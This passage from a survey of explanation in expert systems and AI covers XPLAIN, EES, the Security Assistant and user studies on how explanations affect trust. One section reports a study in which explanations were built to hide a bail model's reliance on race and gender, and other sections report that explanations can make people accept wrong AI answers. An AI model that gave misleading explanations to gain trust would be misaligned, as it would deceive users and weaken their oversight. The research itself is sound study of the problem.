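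Users also have to see the label. A button marked "Why?" encourages people to read the answer as the planner's own reason, even if the manual says otherwise. A fairer answer about the thin shaft would state that the advice on ceramic inserts supports 360, that the advice on vibration supports a lower speed, and that the planner may have used neither. Only experiments could show whether users would remember that last point when deciding how far to trust the planner.

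## Can an explanation be understandable and still come from the actual reasoning?

RIETO's users need a warning because its answers may have nothing to do with how the planner worked. William Swartout and Johanna Moore wanted explanations that didn't need such a warning. They agreed with Wick and Thompson that replaying a trace explains very little. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, they called MYCIN's approach the "recap as explanation myth". But they blamed the knowledge that expert systems reasoned with, and thought a system with better knowledge could report what it had really done in a way its users understood.

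### Fidelity first

Swartout and Moore's 1993 chapter reviewed this work and set out what a good explanation needs. Moore and Paris had already published a list of such requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991). The first is fidelity, this literature's word for faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Cécile Paris had also co-written the 1988 paper that separated the line of reasoning from the line of explanation, so she had worked in both camps.

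Moore and Paris hold that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They conclude that an explainer has to compose its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. It can't rely on sentences a programmer wrote in advance, because programs change. Swartout gives the example of a medical program for adults. When someone enters an infant's details, it displays a message that the patient is too young. If a programmer later extends the program to infants but overlooks one of these messages, the explanation becomes false, and nothing in the program reveals the mismatch.

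This is a good argument against prepared text, and it also counts against REX's separate textbook knowledge, which can go out of date in the same way. But sharing knowledge is not enough for fidelity. RIETO reads the planner's own knowledge base and can still justify a value with a rule that the planner never applied. An explainer also needs a record of what the system did with its knowledge. Moore and Paris include such a record in the first of their eight other requirements:

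- Several sources of knowledge: the explainer can draw on definitions, facts about the field, problem-solving methods and a history of what the system did.
- Naturalness: its explanations follow the patterns of human conversation, and a whole dialogue hangs together.
- Responsiveness: it can answer follow-up questions, or try again if the user is not satisfied.
- Flexibility: it has more than one way of answering the same question.
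- Sensitivity: its answers take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem, and the conversation so far.
- Extensibility: builders can add types of question that nobody foresaw.
- Portability: its general strategies work in different fields, and builders can add special ones.
- Adaptability: it improves its strategies through experience with users.

A reconstructive explainer could also meet most of these requirements. The camps disagree about fidelity, because it prevents the explainer from filling gaps in the system's reasoning. Anything users will need to hear must therefore be in the system before it solves its first problem.

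### Strategy in NEOMYCIN

Clancey's NEOMYCIN is the simplest example of this approach. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because of the numbers on two rules, so it had no medical strategy to report. According to Lacave and Díez, NEOMYCIN has a classification of diseases, explicit causal knowledge, and meta-rules, which are rules about how to use the medical knowledge. The meta-rules guide the reasoning, so when NEOMYCIN cites one to explain its strategy, it reports something that affected the consultation.

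### How XPLAIN worked

Strategy explains why a program asks one question before another, but a physician may also want to know why a step is medically right. The programmers of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor knew these reasons but left them out of the code. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares the resulting program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. Swartout therefore had another program write the advisor and record why it included each step.

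XPLAIN starts with a domain model, which holds facts about the field, many of them about causes and effects. For example, low potassium in the blood increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. High calcium and too much digitalis do the same. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

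XPLAIN also has a set of domain principles, which are general methods for getting things done. Each principle has a goal, a rationale and a method. The table shows one principle before and after XPLAIN applies it to potassium.

| Part | General principle | Applied to potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anticipate a drug's toxicity | Anticipate digitalis toxicity |
| Rationale | A finding causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug also causes it | Low potassium can lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so can more digitalis |
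| Method | If the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it | If potassium is low, reduce the digitalis; otherwise maintain it |

The automatic program writer turns these materials into a working advisor. It starts with a very general goal, to administer digitalis, and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. For that goal it finds the principle in the table and searches the domain model for anything that fits the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so the program writer makes a copy of the method for each. It then breaks down the goals in those copies, such as determining whether potassium is low, until it reaches basic operations that the computer can carry out.

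The two copies don't specify what to do when a patient has both low potassium and high calcium. The writer treats this as another goal. Each finding calls for its own reduction in the digitalis dose, so the writer connects the two steps, and the second reduces the dose already lowered by the first. If each step cut the dose by a quarter, a patient with both findings would get 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the usual amount. For a drug where one reduction covered both findings, the patient would get 75%.

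As it works, the writer builds a refinement record, a tree with the most general goal at the top and the basic operations at the bottom. A physician consults only the finished advisor, which stays the same from one patient to the next. When the physician types "why?", an English generator finds the current step in the tree, the goal above it, and the principle that put the step there.

The old advisor could explain a question about calcium only by listing its goals: to begin therapy, to check sensitivities as part of that, and to check the sensitivity due to calcium. When XPLAIN's version asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", the reply follows the three parts of the principle. The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis increases automaticity too. The program will therefore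 reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks why the program needs the calcium level, the reply is shorter and compares calcium to potassium, because the generator tracks what it has already explained.

XPLAIN also reduced the clutter in the old explanations. Whoever writes a principle marks the steps in its method that only keep records, and the generator leaves them out of explanations for physicians.

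Making the reasons explicit can expose weak ones. The old advisor listed thyroid disease and old age as factors that increase sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout came to think this was a mistake, because both mainly affect the kidneys and slow the drug's removal from the body. The principle in the table would not apply to them, because it requires a finding that causes the same dangerous change as the drug. The old code contained no such principle to check the factors against.

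### Which reasoning does XPLAIN report?

The finished advisor checks the potassium level and adjusts the dose, much as the old one did, without using the link between potassium and ventricular fibrillation. The writer used that link earlier, when it built the check into the advisor. XPLAIN's answer therefore accurately describes both what the advisor is doing and why the writer made it do so.

Deleting a fact shows how this differs from reconstruction. If a knowledge engineer removed the link between potassium and automaticity and ran the writer again, the principle would no longer fit potassium. The new advisor would not reduce the dose because of potassium, and the explanation for that step would disappear too. If the same link were removed from a separate knowledge base like REX's, the expert system would still reduce the dose, and the explainer would need another argument.

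The connection holds only while people make their changes through the writer. If a programmer edited the finished advisor directly, its behaviour would no longer match the record. An explanation can also be faithful to the advisor's reasoning but rest on a false fact in the domain model. If somebody wrongly entered a harmless finding as a cause of increased automaticity, the writer would produce an advisor that reduced the dose unnecessarily and could faithfully explain why in fluent English. A physician who knew the subject might notice the false claim on the screen, but a beginner probably would not.

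Swartout expected readers to object that getting a program to write an expert system is too hard. The original plan was to create the development records by hand. The automatic writer made that unnecessary, but Swartout set aside several problems that such programs usually face, including how to choose between ways of implementing a step, how to recover from dead ends and how to make the result efficient. XPLAIN rewrote major portions of an existing advisor, which shows that the approach can work but is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to build a system from scratch.

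### What the Explainable Expert Systems project added

XPLAIN could not help users who did not understand its terms. In Swartout's trials, the old advisor asked whether a patient's renal function was stable. One user had a patient whose kidneys were working abnormally but no worse than before, and did not know whether this counted as stable. It did count, but the user had to learn that from Swartout.

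Swartout's next project, Explainable Expert Systems (EES), was a framework for building systems that could explain their terms as well as their actions and strategies. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that poor explanations and difficult maintenance both arose because nobody had recorded the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. Recording them was therefore meant to help developers too.

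Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the framework with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests ways to improve the style of programs in the language Common Lisp. One suggestion is to replace the command SETQ with SETF. A conventional expert system would just have a rule to this effect. EES derives the suggestion from more general knowledge, in these steps:

1. The user wants to make a program easier to maintain. A general plan calls for applying transformations that improve maintainability.
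2. The program writer has no plan for doing this directly. The domain model includes the fact that every transformation is either local, affecting one expression, or distributed, affecting several places. The writer splits the goal in two accordingly.
3. It has no plan for the local ones either. The domain model defines a transformation that improves maintainability as one that replaces something with a more general equivalent, so the writer restates the goal in those terms.
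4. It still has no plan for handling all such transformations at once, so it creates a separate goal for each. One of these is to replace SETQ with SETF, and it does have a plan for that.

The writer records every step, including the restatements. XPLAIN recorded how a principle applied to a particular case, and EES also records how the writer reworded a goal until it found a plan that fitted. In this example, the restatement in step 3 contains the reason for the suggestion.

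A user who asks "why?" is first told that the program is trying to improve maintainability and that replacing SETQ with SETF does so. If the user asked "why?" again, MYCIN would move up the tree and explain why it wanted to improve maintainability. Most people, though, would be asking why SETF improves maintainability, since that is the last thing they read. EES interprets the question this way and answers from the restatement that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF works with any "generalized variable". The user asks what that is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?". EES then gives examples.

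To respond to "Huh?", the program needs a record of what it was trying to explain and which method it has already tried. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that records its goals in the conversation, its plans for achieving them and its assumptions about the user. EES therefore keeps one record of how it reached its advice and another of how it has explained that advice, so it can explain the advice differently while staying faithful to the reasoning that produced it.

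Paris admits in a footnote that some programmers will disagree that SETF makes a program easier to maintain. They can at least see which claim they disagree with, which is an advantage by Southwick's standard. A programmer who rejects the claim that general commands are easier to maintain is disputing the reasoning that produced the suggestion, whereas refuting a reconstructed argument may not address the system's actual reasons.

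EES still has to choose among the reasons in its record. When a user asks why they should follow a suggestion, its answer is meant to persuade them. In the SETF example, it finds six goals that the replacement serves. It assumes that the user shares two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain, and mentions the second, which is more specific. The designers can also set it to prefer goals that the user is already known to share.

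This is harmless when the goals don't conflict. But suppose a hospital's advisor recommended a drug partly because it suited the patient and partly because the hospital had surplus stock. An explainer that preferred shared goals would tend to mention the patient and leave out the surplus. Everything it told the user would be in the record, but the user would still be missing something important. Fidelity rules out invented reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the explainer will include the reasons a user would most want to challenge.

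### Who does the extra work?

EES was also used outside Lisp. Moore and Paris list other systems that used it to diagnose faults in a space station and in computer networks, and to help physicians treat patients in cardiac intensive care. Many of the explanation strategies worked across these fields without changes.

Even so, Barzilay and colleagues observed in 1998 that expert system developers had not been eager to adopt such frameworks. They thought developers might find the extra modelling burdensome because it seems to have little to do with making the system reason well. They also doubted that the same person would often be an expert both in a field and in communicating about it.

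Neches and colleagues' point about maintenance partly answers the first complaint. The principle for anticipating digitalis toxicity could apply to any drug, so the effort might be worthwhile for a team planning several medical advisors, while a team that wanted only one would do the same work for less benefit. Barzilay and colleagues give no figures on how many developers had tried EES or why they gave it up, so their explanation for its slow spread is plausible but untested.

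One objection to REX is that its search for a causal chain repeats much of the expert system's work. Computers can easily repeat a search, so the larger burden probably falls on whoever builds the explainer, who has to give it enough knowledge to reason about the field again.

Barzilay and colleagues report that Wick had argued in 1993, "on philosophical grounds", against separating reasoning from explanation. Wick gave explanation its own process but regarded explaining as a form of problem solving, and on that view reasoning about dams or infections is part of what an explainer should do. Barzilay and colleagues reply on practical grounds that the specialist who builds the reasoning should not also have to build the explanations, and that the person who builds the explanations should not have to reproduce the reasoning.

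Their reply is persuasive as advice on organizing a project, but they overlook the chance that a second line of reasoning will expose a mistake.

### The Security Assistant

Barzilay and colleagues' design keeps a second representation of the field, as REX does, but the expert system fills it in while reasoning. By the time the system reaches its conclusion, the material for the explanation is ready, and no other program has to search for a causal chain.

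They built it for the Security Assistant, an expert system that helps software engineers protect valuable data. It asks about the data, the sites where the engineers' system will run, and the kinds of damage that concern them. It then looks for a defence against each kind of damage. If it finds none, it works out how an attacker could cause the damage and what would make the attack possible, then looks for a way to prevent that. For example, nobody can protect a database from intruders by disabling every text editor, but an intruder has to gain access before altering anything, so a defence against illegal access protects the database too.

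In the published example, the threat is that someone will substitute false data for a file called "ftdplan". The Security Assistant recommends nondiscretionary security measures, which are controls that ordinary users cannot change for themselves, at a site called Ramstein. The second representation contains this chain:

illegal local login → illegal access → direct modification of the file → substitution

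The measures prevent the login at the start of the chain. From this material, a text planner can produce a full paragraph for a printed report, tracing the chain from the login to the substitution. It can also produce a single sentence for the screen that recommends the measures, with one link to the damage they prevent and another to the data they protect. Every relation in the representation, and every attribute (such as the cost of a defence), has one of two levels of importance, so the planner can leave out the less important ones in a shorter text. Some relations and attributes also depend on others, so the planner should mention that a defence prevents an attack only if it also mentions that the attack causes damage.

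The second representation is simpler than the knowledge behind the reasoning. In the expert system, the relation between a defence and the damage it prevents has five parts:

prevents(*defence*, *where it is installed*, *damage*, *where it prevents the damage*, *what would negate it*)

For explanations, Barzilay and colleagues reduce this to two:

prevent(*defence*, *damage*)

They argue that people naturally think in simple relations like this, while the longer version suits a machine. The Ramstein text is easy to follow, but the simpler relation cannot express what would negate the defence. Suppose the measures work only if nobody tampers with the login software. The expert system could take this into account, but the engineer would read only that the measures prevent illegal logins. That statement would come from the system's actual reasoning but omit a condition the reasoning depended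 on.

Building the explainer takes several people. A knowledge engineer first creates the expert system in whatever way is convenient. A specialist in the field then writes some sample explanations, and a "communication engineer" studies them to identify the concepts and relations they use. This engineer designs the second representation and, with the others' help, works out how it corresponds to the expert system's knowledge. Finally, the knowledge engineer adds rules that fill in the second representation during the reasoning. This is still a good deal of work, though it comes later than in EES and falls mostly on someone else.

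Those added rules are also where the explanation could differ from the reasoning. If a knowledge engineer later gave the Security Assistant a new kind of defence but forgot to add the rule that reports it, the explanation would have a gap. The explanation could also be wrong if someone changed the reasoning without updating the reporting rule. Moore and Paris's objection to prepared text applies here on a smaller scale, because part of the explanation still depends on people updating the reporting rules whenever they change the reasoning.

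Barzilay and colleagues also acknowledge that their explainer can explain to an engineer why the Security Assistant recommends something, but not readily why it is asking a question, because they did not intend the second representation to imitate the system's reasoning. MYCIN could explain why it was asking a question from the beginning.

### Conveying the search

In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes ask for less fidelity to the system's reasoning than Moore and Paris do, but more than Wick and Thompson do. They accept that even an artificial tree of reasons can be useful, and that it need not reflect the whole reasoning process. But it should give the user at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and how the system searched for a solution.

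In the car example, suppose again that the program found the clogged filter by testing everything else first, and that the explainer argues from the spluttering engine. The argument is sound, but it could lead the driver to think that the program went straight from that symptom to the filter. The explainer could correct this impression by briefly adding that the program had first ruled out the ignition and the cooling. The driver would also learn that the conclusion depends on those tests, so if one of them was done carelessly, the filter may be fine.

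Fennel and Johannes do not define how much of a feeling is enough, and a user could understand the search and still be wrong about which evidence determined the conclusion. Their requirement is still useful as a minimum, because it means the explainer must be accurate about the method, which is what a purely reconstructive explanation most easily misrepresents.

In their design, an explanation system sits beside the expert system and matches it layer by layer, from the data to the rules about strategy. The explanation system does not have to be able to solve the original problem. They believe Wick and Thompson require this ability, but REX does not seem to need it, because it receives its conclusion from the expert system.

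They also recommend writing rules in the form "if, then, because". MYCIN's tetracycline rule would then have included its reason, "because the drug discolours children's teeth", and Clancey would have had the answer to the question that puzzled him. This takes far less work than building an automatic program writer. But if the "because" is only a sentence for display, the program can run without it, and an engineer can change the rule and leave the old reason in place. XPLAIN's reasons take more work because its program writer has to use them.

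### Comparing the designs

XPLAIN and EES show that an explanation can be understandable and still come from the actual reasoning, if that reasoning includes how the program was written. Both relied on knowledge that people had expressed in words and causal links before the system used it. Their builders had to do this work in advance, while REX's builders had to create a second body of knowledge that might not match the first. The table compares these designs with the earlier ones, and its last column lists the faults that are hardest for a user to detect.

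| Design | Source of the explanation | Coupling | Extra work for the builder | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The trace and its rules, put into English | Tight | Little | A rule may be unsound, and the reason for it is missing |
| NEOMYCIN | The trace, with explicit rules about strategy | Tight | Separating strategy from medical knowledge | A sensible strategy may lend credit to a bad medical rule |
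| XPLAIN | The record of how the program writer built the system | Tight, and covers the design as well | A domain model, principles and an automatic writer | A false fact can produce both a wrong step and its justification |
| EES | The same kind of record, with definitions and a history of the conversation | Tight, but with a choice of which reasons to give | As for XPLAIN, plus terminology and strategies for dialogue | A reason that the user would object to may go unmentioned |
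| Security Assistant | A simpler representation that the expert system fills in as it reasons | Moderate | A model for communication and rules to fill it in | Conditions may disappear in the simpler version, or a reporting rule may be out of date |
| Fennel and Johannes's design | Stored reasons, diagrams and text linked to the rules | Moderate, since it should convey the search | Writing and linking the material | A stored reason may no longer match its rule |
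| REX | Clues from the expert system and separate textbook knowledge | Adjustable | A second knowledge base | The explainer may find a good argument that the system never used, even for a wrong conclusion |
| RIETO | The planner's knowledge base, without the trace | Loose | Recording the reasons and sources for rules | The rule on the screen may have played no part in the plan |

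## Which explanations help the people who receive them?

RIETO's explanations might be enjoyable to read, increase a machinist's trust in its plans, teach him how the planner works, or help him choose better cutting speeds. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others. A pleasant explanation can support a bad plan, and a machinist who trusts every plan more will spoil more metal when the planner is wrong. Wick and Thompson tested none of these effects on users, so their claim that reconstruction gives better explanations depends on other people's experiments.

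Few studies of expert systems test which explanations help the people who receive them. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, searched four databases in August 2016 and selected 217 studies of explanation in software that gives advice. They classed 190 as descriptions of a technique or tool and only 22 as evaluations, though some of the 190 may also contain a small test.

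### What physicians asked for

The survey that the MYCIN team relied on measured what physicians wanted. For *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) sent a questionnaire to physicians who had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and to a random sample of Stanford's medical faculty and affiliated physicians. The 146 who replied rated 15 things a consultation program might have to do, on a scale from −2 to +2.

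The physicians gave their highest rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions. Being portable and available at any time scored 1.14, and imitating physicians' thought processes scored 0.64. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so the physicians were willing to use a program that was sometimes wrong, as long as it explained its decisions. Explanations for such users have to help them notice the program's errors.

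More than half of the respondents had signed up for a computing course, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it, but the ratings of these demands hardly differed between groups of physicians. The larger limitation is that the physicians didn't compare any explanations. They might have been equally happy with a trace, a reconstruction or neither. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", even though a persuasive explanation does more harm than an unpersuasive one when the diagnosis is wrong.

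### Changing an auditor's mind

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested persuasion directly. Twenty practising auditors read six conclusions from a simulated expert system about a hypothetical medical products company. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the auditors rated their belief in each conclusion, chose one of three types of explanation, and then rated their belief again. A trace listed the system's steps, a justification gave a causal argument for each step, and a strategy explanation gave the goals that guided the system.

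The explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. The auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time reading them.

This is some evidence that people want more than a list of rules, which both sides of the debate over reconstruction already believed. It does not show that a separate reasoning process should supply the additional explanation. The experimenters wrote the system's output themselves, so the study did not test any explanation program. Their justifications supported steps the system had supposedly taken, and XPLAIN could produce justifications of this kind from its record of how the program was written. REX could have produced something similar, and the auditors could not tell whether an argument came from the system's design or from a textbook.

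The comparison between explanation types is also less reliable because the auditors chose which explanations to read. Auditors who were already wavering might have been more likely to ask for a justification. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues write in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that earlier studies were generally limited by their use of simulated systems, which mostly offered explanations only after the recommendation.

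Most importantly, the experiment measured whether belief increased but not whether the increase was justified. Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where nobody can readily check whether a decision is correct. Those are also the fields where a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion is hardest to catch. In the same year, Swinney studied 41 auditors out of concern that an expert system's favourable explanation could make an auditor less sceptical.

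Experiments on forecasting give more mixed results for justifications. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes an earlier study in which some people read how a program had made its forecast and others read what the forecast meant. Both kinds of explanation increased acceptance of the forecast.

Gönül and colleagues then kept the forecasts the same and varied only the wording of the explanations. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a forecast for the next period and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The explanations were long or short, and confident or tentative. Students stayed closer to the program's ranges when the explanation was long and confident. These ranges were no more accurate than the others, so a program could gain acceptance by always giving long, confident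 explanations, without improving its advice.

Greater acceptance can still be an improvement. In earlier experiments that Gönül and colleagues cite, students kept ignoring a program's good advice even when they could see it outperforming them and were paid for performance. If a program is usually right and people usually ignore it, almost any persuasive explanation will improve their decisions. Whether persuasion helps therefore depends on how often the program is wrong and whether the explanation makes people accept its errors too.

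### A network that talks like a player

The next explainer took reconstruction further than REX, and its designers said so openly. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to explain its behaviour as if a human had performed it. They used the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, and the researchers used their remarks to write a grammar that could generate similar sentences. They then trained a neural network to produce a suitable sentence for each move.

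In the later version, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the network directly on players' spoken explanations. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone for the player to explain the move. Sixty players produced over 2,000 explanations. The network learned to turn a description of the game into an explanation, much as a translation program turns one language into another. Its input was the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. For a move up, it might generate the explanation that the path ahead was clear, so it was safe to go forward.

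This is reconstruction because the network starts from a finished move and supplies a reason that a player might have given. A program can learn Frogger by trial and error, estimating how much each move is worth in each situation, but the explaining network does not receive those estimates. Two programs that made the same move on the same board would get the same explanation, even if they had chosen it in different ways.

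REX had to find a path through causes and effects that somebody had written down. The Frogger network has no such knowledge base and instead learned which remarks go with which situations. This avoids the largest task in building a system like REX, but it leaves no causal links for an engineer to inspect and no textbook for a user to consult. Nothing checks that the network's explanations are true, either. One person who judged them lost confidence in some that mentioned an object that wasn't on the screen.

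The players' own explanations were probably reconstructions in part, like the reasons people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, because the players spoke after making their moves and could edit the transcripts.

### What people liked about it

The 2017 study asked 53 people to imagine being trapped in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots behave identically. One gave the network's explanations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People ranked the explaining robot most satisfying. Some found it fun, and one said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

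In a 2019 study by Ehsan and colleagues, 128 people rated explanations of five moves for how much confidence they inspired, how human they sounded, how well they justified the move and how much they helped the rater understand it. The network's explanations scored higher on all four than explanations picked at random from the players' remarks, but lower than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random remarks are a low standard, and the study did not compare the network's explanations with accurate reports of how a program had chosen its moves.

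It could not have done so for these moves, because human players had made them. The raters gained confidence in a character whose moves no program had chosen. Their ratings are good evidence that the sentences sounded sensible, but not that they helped anyone understand a program.

Another 65 people compared two versions of the network. One saw only a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog, which was enough for a program to learn to play well. The other saw the whole board. Most people preferred the second:

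| Question | Preferred the small window | Preferred the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the program's ability? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected move? | 18 | 45 |

They liked the longer explanations because these seemed to show planning. One person thought they would let people "understand the full reasoning behind the movements", and another expected to use them to fix a fault. But the apparent planning came from the information given to the explainer. A program that had played with the small window might have chosen the same move without using any information about the far side of the river. Someone who tried to repair that program's long-term plan would be looking for a plan it didn't have.

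The raters' sense that they understood the program was therefore a poor guide to whether they actually did. Ehsan and colleagues accept that their explanations need not reflect the program's true decision process, and suggest adding other techniques when people need a deeper or more accurate account.

Accurate information does not always produce understanding either. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* summarizes a 2007 study by Tullio and colleagues, who put displays outside four managers' offices for six weeks to show how interruptible each manager was. Some workers also saw the evidence behind the estimate, such as whether the manager was typing. Interviews showed that several mistaken beliefs persisted, including that the managers controlled the displays themselves. Only three participants correctly concluded that the system used a statistical model. A trace that only lists the evidence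 could also fail to produce understanding.

### Trust in a model that people would reject

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured what happens when a misunderstanding hides something important. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

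The model was a set of if-then rules, so that students could read it. A program produced three explanations of the model, which were also sets of rules and gave nearly the same predictions. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Predictions that match the model | Students who would trust it |
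|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four facts | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of them | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the facts students wanted | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is much too large for that.

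The fourth column gives what Lakkaraju and Bastani call "fidelity", which measures whether an explanation predicts the same outputs as the model. This differs from the fidelity that Moore and Paris required, because an explanation can match the model's outputs while naming the wrong causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani's simplest proof uses two facts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are always equal. The model predicts 1 when *x*₂ is at least 0, and the explanation predicts 1 when *x*₁ is at least 0. They always agree, but the explanation does not mention *x*₂, the fact that the model uses.

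Real facts are rarely identical, but a combination of permitted facts can stand in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani work out how far this can go. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let *r* be the share in which the best acceptable model disagrees with it, and *a* the extra disagreement from allowing only acceptable explanations of that second model. An acceptable-looking explanation of the original model then needs to disagree with it in no more than

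*e* + 2*r* + *a*

of cases. If the three shares are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the explanation can hide race and gender and still match at least 96.5% of the model's predictions.

They told their program to leave out race and gender and to include as many of the wanted facts as possible. A reconstructive explainer can do something similar without a deceitful designer. If it chooses the path that listeners will find most reasonable, it will tend to cite a defendant's jail record rather than race whenever both fit the prediction.

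The study also suggests that a warning may not be enough to protect users. RIETO, for example, could display a warning that the planner may not have used the rule on the screen. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender still trusted the model. The warning may have had some effect, which the study couldn't measure without an unwarned group, but it clearly wasn't enough for most of these students.

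Letting people ask their own questions looked more promising. When six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. The students had to think of the right question, as RIETO's users did with "why not?", but most law students would think to ask about race. A cause that nobody suspected, like the numbering of MYCIN's rules, would be harder to find this way.

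### Accepting wrong answers from language models

The law students judged a model as a whole. To find out whether explanations improve individual decisions, researchers need to show people both right and wrong answers and vary the explanation while keeping the answers the same. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this with large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

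The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a basic payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four chosen at random.

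Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, and a third saw a summary of that text. For the other two groups, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an explanation after R1 answered. One of these groups received arguments that the answer was right, and the other received arguments for and against it.

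The table gives the share of answers that people accepted as correct. Palod and colleagues report recall *R*, the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision *P*, the share of accepted answers that were right. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from these two. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is *R*(1/*P* − 1).

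| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument is a very loosely coupled form of reconstruction, in which a separate process receives a conclusion and argues for it. It increased acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. People who read it judged slightly less accurately than those who read the trace. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Wick and Thompson's claim directly, and it gives no sign that a separately built explanation helps more than a trace. The test is imperfect because a language model's trace,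 unlike MYCIN's, is not a log of the rules it applied.

The samples are also small. With roughly a hundred judgements about wrong answers in each group, a difference of 5 points may be chance. Palod and colleagues draw firmer conclusions than their figures allow. They write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although those who read the trace made just as many correct judgements.

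People who read the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who read the two-sided explanation. That works well when the model is usually right. If each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same and nine in ten answers were right, people who read the trace would judge about 73% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for people who read both sides. If only one in five were right, the figures would be 51% and 56%. The two-sided explanation is therefore most useful where errors are common or serious. It resembles the answer RIETO gives to "why not?", except that people did not have to propose an alternative to get it.

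People rated the trace and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, yet nobody judged more accurately than those who read the trace.

A second experiment found a much larger benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's predictions got 48.5% right, less than if they had copied it. Explanations by human experts raised the figure to 55.5%, and explanations by a language model raised it to 72.5%. People with the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions. They also answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions where the prediction was wrong, more than any other group, so the explanations did more than make people agree with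 the predictions.

One likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions can be answered from the text on the page. A reader can check an explanation against the passage and notice a step that doesn't follow, whereas the high-school graduates had little to check a physics argument against. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study. Traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, while arguments on both sides seemed most helpful to people who doubted they could solve it. But even on the LSAT, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

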